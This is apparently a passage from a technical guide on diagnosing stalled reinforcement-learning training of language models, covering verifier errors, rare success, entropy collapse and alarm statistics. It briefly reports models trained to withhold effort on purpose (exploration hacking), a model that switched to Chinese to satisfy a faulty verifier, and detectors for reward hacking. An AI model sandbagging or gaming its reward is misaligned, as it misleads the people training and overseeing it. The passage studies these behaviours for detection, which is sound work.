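A model could also withhold effort on purpose. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that monitors could distinguish test models trained to do this from incapable ones, although the trained models stated their intent in their reasoning.

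### Faulty verifiers and answer parsers

It makes sense to check the verifier first, because a fault there makes every count of successes wrong. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and every rollout hit that limit before it was complete. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% did, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

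Other faults affect only some correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of rule-based verifiers that fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) traces wrongful rejections mainly to ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and collected these rates:

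| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct mathematics answers that rule-based verifiers reject | 7–14% |
| Correct general-science answers that they reject | 42–65% |
| Exact rewrites of a reference answer that four common configurations reject | 5–46% |
| Correct answers among 226,000 rejected responses | 38.5% |

The last figure is a share of rejected answers, so it also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones. Correct answers would make up 9% of rejections if the model is right half the time, and 47% if it is right 90% of the time.

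Random rejections mostly slow learning. In the toy model, rejecting a random share f of correct answers makes the plateau 1/(1−f) times as long. At the rejection rates for mathematics, the plateau would be 8–16% longer, which is unlikely to be the main reason a run looks stuck. At the worst rate for science, it would be almost three times as long. Gupta and Joshi report that wrongful rejections in real training slowed early learning and lowered final accuracy. Using a small model to recheck rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step about 6% longer.

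Rejecting correct answers is more serious when it always affects the same kind of answer. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which rejecting correct answers across a whole domain produced a plateau. When the verifier rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Reward can therefore jump just because the model has found a format the verifier accepts.

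Verifiers may also reject correct answers more often on hard problems. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. That measurement did not come from a training run, but it is a reason to test the verifier on the problems where the model is stuck. If the verifier accepts all of 100 varied correct answers to those problems, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rejection rate for correct answers is about 3%. When a model gives the same answer to a prompt almost every time and never earns a reward, the reference answer may be wrong.

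Wrongly accepted answers are a particular problem when success is rare. At least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics verifiers accept are correct. If a model is right half the time, a verifier can reach that figure while accepting about 1% of wrong answers. If a model on a plateau is right once in 1,000 attempts, a verifier with the same error rate would give about ten of every eleven rewards to wrong answers.

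### No success or rare success

If the verifier works, the next question is whether the model ever succeeds. After the run that spent 156 steps at zero reward, Verma began recommending a stopping rule set before launch, such as changing the task if the first steps produce no rewards and no groups with mixed results.

A short trial can lead to stopping a slow run by mistake. With 768 attempts per step, a policy that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 22% chance of no success in its first 20 steps. The model trained on DELTA's HAS puzzles had a success rate below one in 10,000 when it started training with the all-or-nothing reward, and it still learned to solve them.

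Comparing long stretches of training helps show whether success is growing. At a success rate of one in 1,000, 50 steps yield about 38 successes, and if the rate doubles, the next 50 yield about 77. That difference is very unlikely to be chance. At one in 10,000, the counts would be about 4 and 8, a difference that could easily be chance, and a comparison as clear as the first would take two stretches of 500 steps.

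A healthy run can look as if it has failed when judged by single steps. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because about 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The other steps had an average reward of 0.48, so the average over all steps was about 0.14. A moving average would have shown that the model was earning rewards.

When reward is flat and most groups have zero variance, Verma recommends continuing if a held-out score is improving and otherwise changing the data, reward or grouping. This rule is sensible when the model already solves some problems. But on a plateau near zero, the held-out score will usually be near zero too, so the rule would probably have led to an unnecessary intervention during much of the HAS plateau.

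### Collapsed exploration and cancelled gains

A policy may have lost the ability to solve a problem it could solve at the start of training. Entropy has a mixed record, so a more direct test is to sample the starting model and the current one equally often on the same unsolved prompts. If the starting model succeeds 20 times in 100,000 attempts and the current one only 3 times, training has made success less likely. Waiting is then unlikely to help, because there are fewer successes to reinforce than there were at the start.

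Gains and losses can cancel only if the model already earns some reward, so cancellation cannot explain a curve that is flat at zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a severe case in which three models trained with their own most common answers as the reference. Across the three, they lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Success rates for individual prompts would reveal this, but they also vary by chance. A model that solves a problem half the time will get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next 25% of the time, even if nothing has changed. Sampling the same checkpoint twice shows how many apparent gains and losses to expect from chance alone.

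### A practitioner's warning thresholds

Verma recommends five panels for a training dashboard and claims that most failed runs show signs of trouble on them 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

| Panel | Warning sign | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Steady fall from about 0.4 towards 0.05 | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps in a row |
| Average reward and its spread | Spread falls to zero | None |
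| Drift from the reference model (KL divergence) | Sudden spike | About 0.5 |
| Gradient norm | Spikes | Clip at 1.0 |
| Format errors | Rising share of outputs that the software cannot parse | None |

On a zero-reward plateau, the reward panel gives no useful information because the average reward and its spread are both zero. The gradient threshold limits update size and is not really an alarm.

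The number of runs behind these thresholds is unknown. Verma calls them starting points and advises readers to measure their own, but gives no run count or false alarm rate with them. Four of the book's appendices summarise 21 runs, many with different settings, and others list further experiments. The early-warning claim also starts from failed runs, so it does not show how often the same signs appear in runs that turn out well.

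Two of the indexed runs show how much the warning time can vary. In one, a four-billion-parameter search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Its attempts became similar and learning stalled, but the run did not crash. If entropy fell at a constant rate, it passed 0.10 near step 186, and the alarm would have come about ten steps later. The actual step is uncertain because Verma interpolated the curve between logged points. The reward had no clear break, so this run can't be used to confirm a lead of 30 to 100 steps.

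In the other run, the entropy of a 14-billion-parameter coding agent fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its responses shrank to about four tokens. At a constant rate of decline, entropy would have passed 0.10 near step 25, so the ten-step rule would have triggered around step 35, after the collapse.

A model can fail to learn even when the panels show no warning signs. A later version of the coding agent, for example, remained stable to step 146 without learning the task. Practitioners also disagree about entropy, the main panel. Verma considers it the most predictive of the five, whereas Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it as a sign of health.

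### What an alarm means

How much to trust an alarm depends on how common the predicted event is. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

Suppose that 30% of flat runs would recover if left alone. A signal fires in 80% of the runs that would recover and in 30% of the rest. Out of 100 flat runs:

| | Signal fires | Signal does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover | 24 | 6 | 30 |
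| Would not recover | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Chance of recovery | 53% | 11% | 30% |

The chance of recovery rises from 30% to about 53% when the signal fires. Continuing is then worthwhile on average if a recovery is worth at least 1.9 times the cost of the extra training. Without the signal, a recovery must be worth at least 9.2 times that cost. Stopping every run without a signal would save compute on 49 runs that would not have recovered, but would lose 6 of the 30 that would have.

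The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%. If only 5% of flat runs would recover, a run with the same signal would have a 12% chance of recovering. The true share is hard to estimate because people stop many flat runs before finding out whether they would have recovered.

Suppose that 5% of runs will develop reward hacking, and a detector catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, so a flagged run has about a 32% chance of hacking. That is enough reason to read the rollouts, but not to stop the run automatically. Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts also has risks.

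If a second detector with the same error rates also fired, and its errors were independent of the first one's, the chance would rise to 81%. Their errors are unlikely to be independent if both detectors are language models reading the same text. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges made such similar errors that their votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

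### Repeated checks and thresholds chosen afterwards

The false alarm rate in the hacking example applies to a whole run. Suppose instead that the detector has a 10% chance of a false alarm at each of ten checks. If the errors were independent, 65% of honest runs would trigger at least one alarm. Even if the detector eventually caught every run that would hack, a run that triggered an alarm would have only about a 7% chance of hacking. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real share of honest runs with an alarm would probably be between 10% and 65%. The false alarm rate should therefore be measured as the share of complete, healthy runs that trigger at least one alarm.

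Choosing a signal or threshold after seeing the results also makes it look better than it is. If three of six finished runs recovered, a signal that is pure noise has a one in 20 chance of being higher in all three recovered runs than in any of the other three, and a threshold could then separate the two groups perfectly. With 20 independent noise signals, the chance that at least one does this is 64%.

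The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. Verma compared four ways to stabilise a mixture-of-experts model. The method with the best validation accuracy at step 40 ranked last on peak training reward over 100 steps, partly because its run ended early. Anyone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have picked the winner. The guide recommends fixing the measure and the budget before the comparison starts.

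An alarm's threshold also needs to be fixed in advance and tested on new runs. A few runs are weak evidence, because an alarm that stays silent in ten healthy runs could still have a false alarm rate as high as 26%.

Interventions can also look effective by chance. If 30% of flat runs recover without intervention, a useless change will seem to work 30% of the time. A fairer test is to copy the checkpoint, change one copy and continue the other as before. A single pair can still mislead, because runs of the same recipe vary. Verma calculates that when scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across random seeds, reliably detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs of each version.
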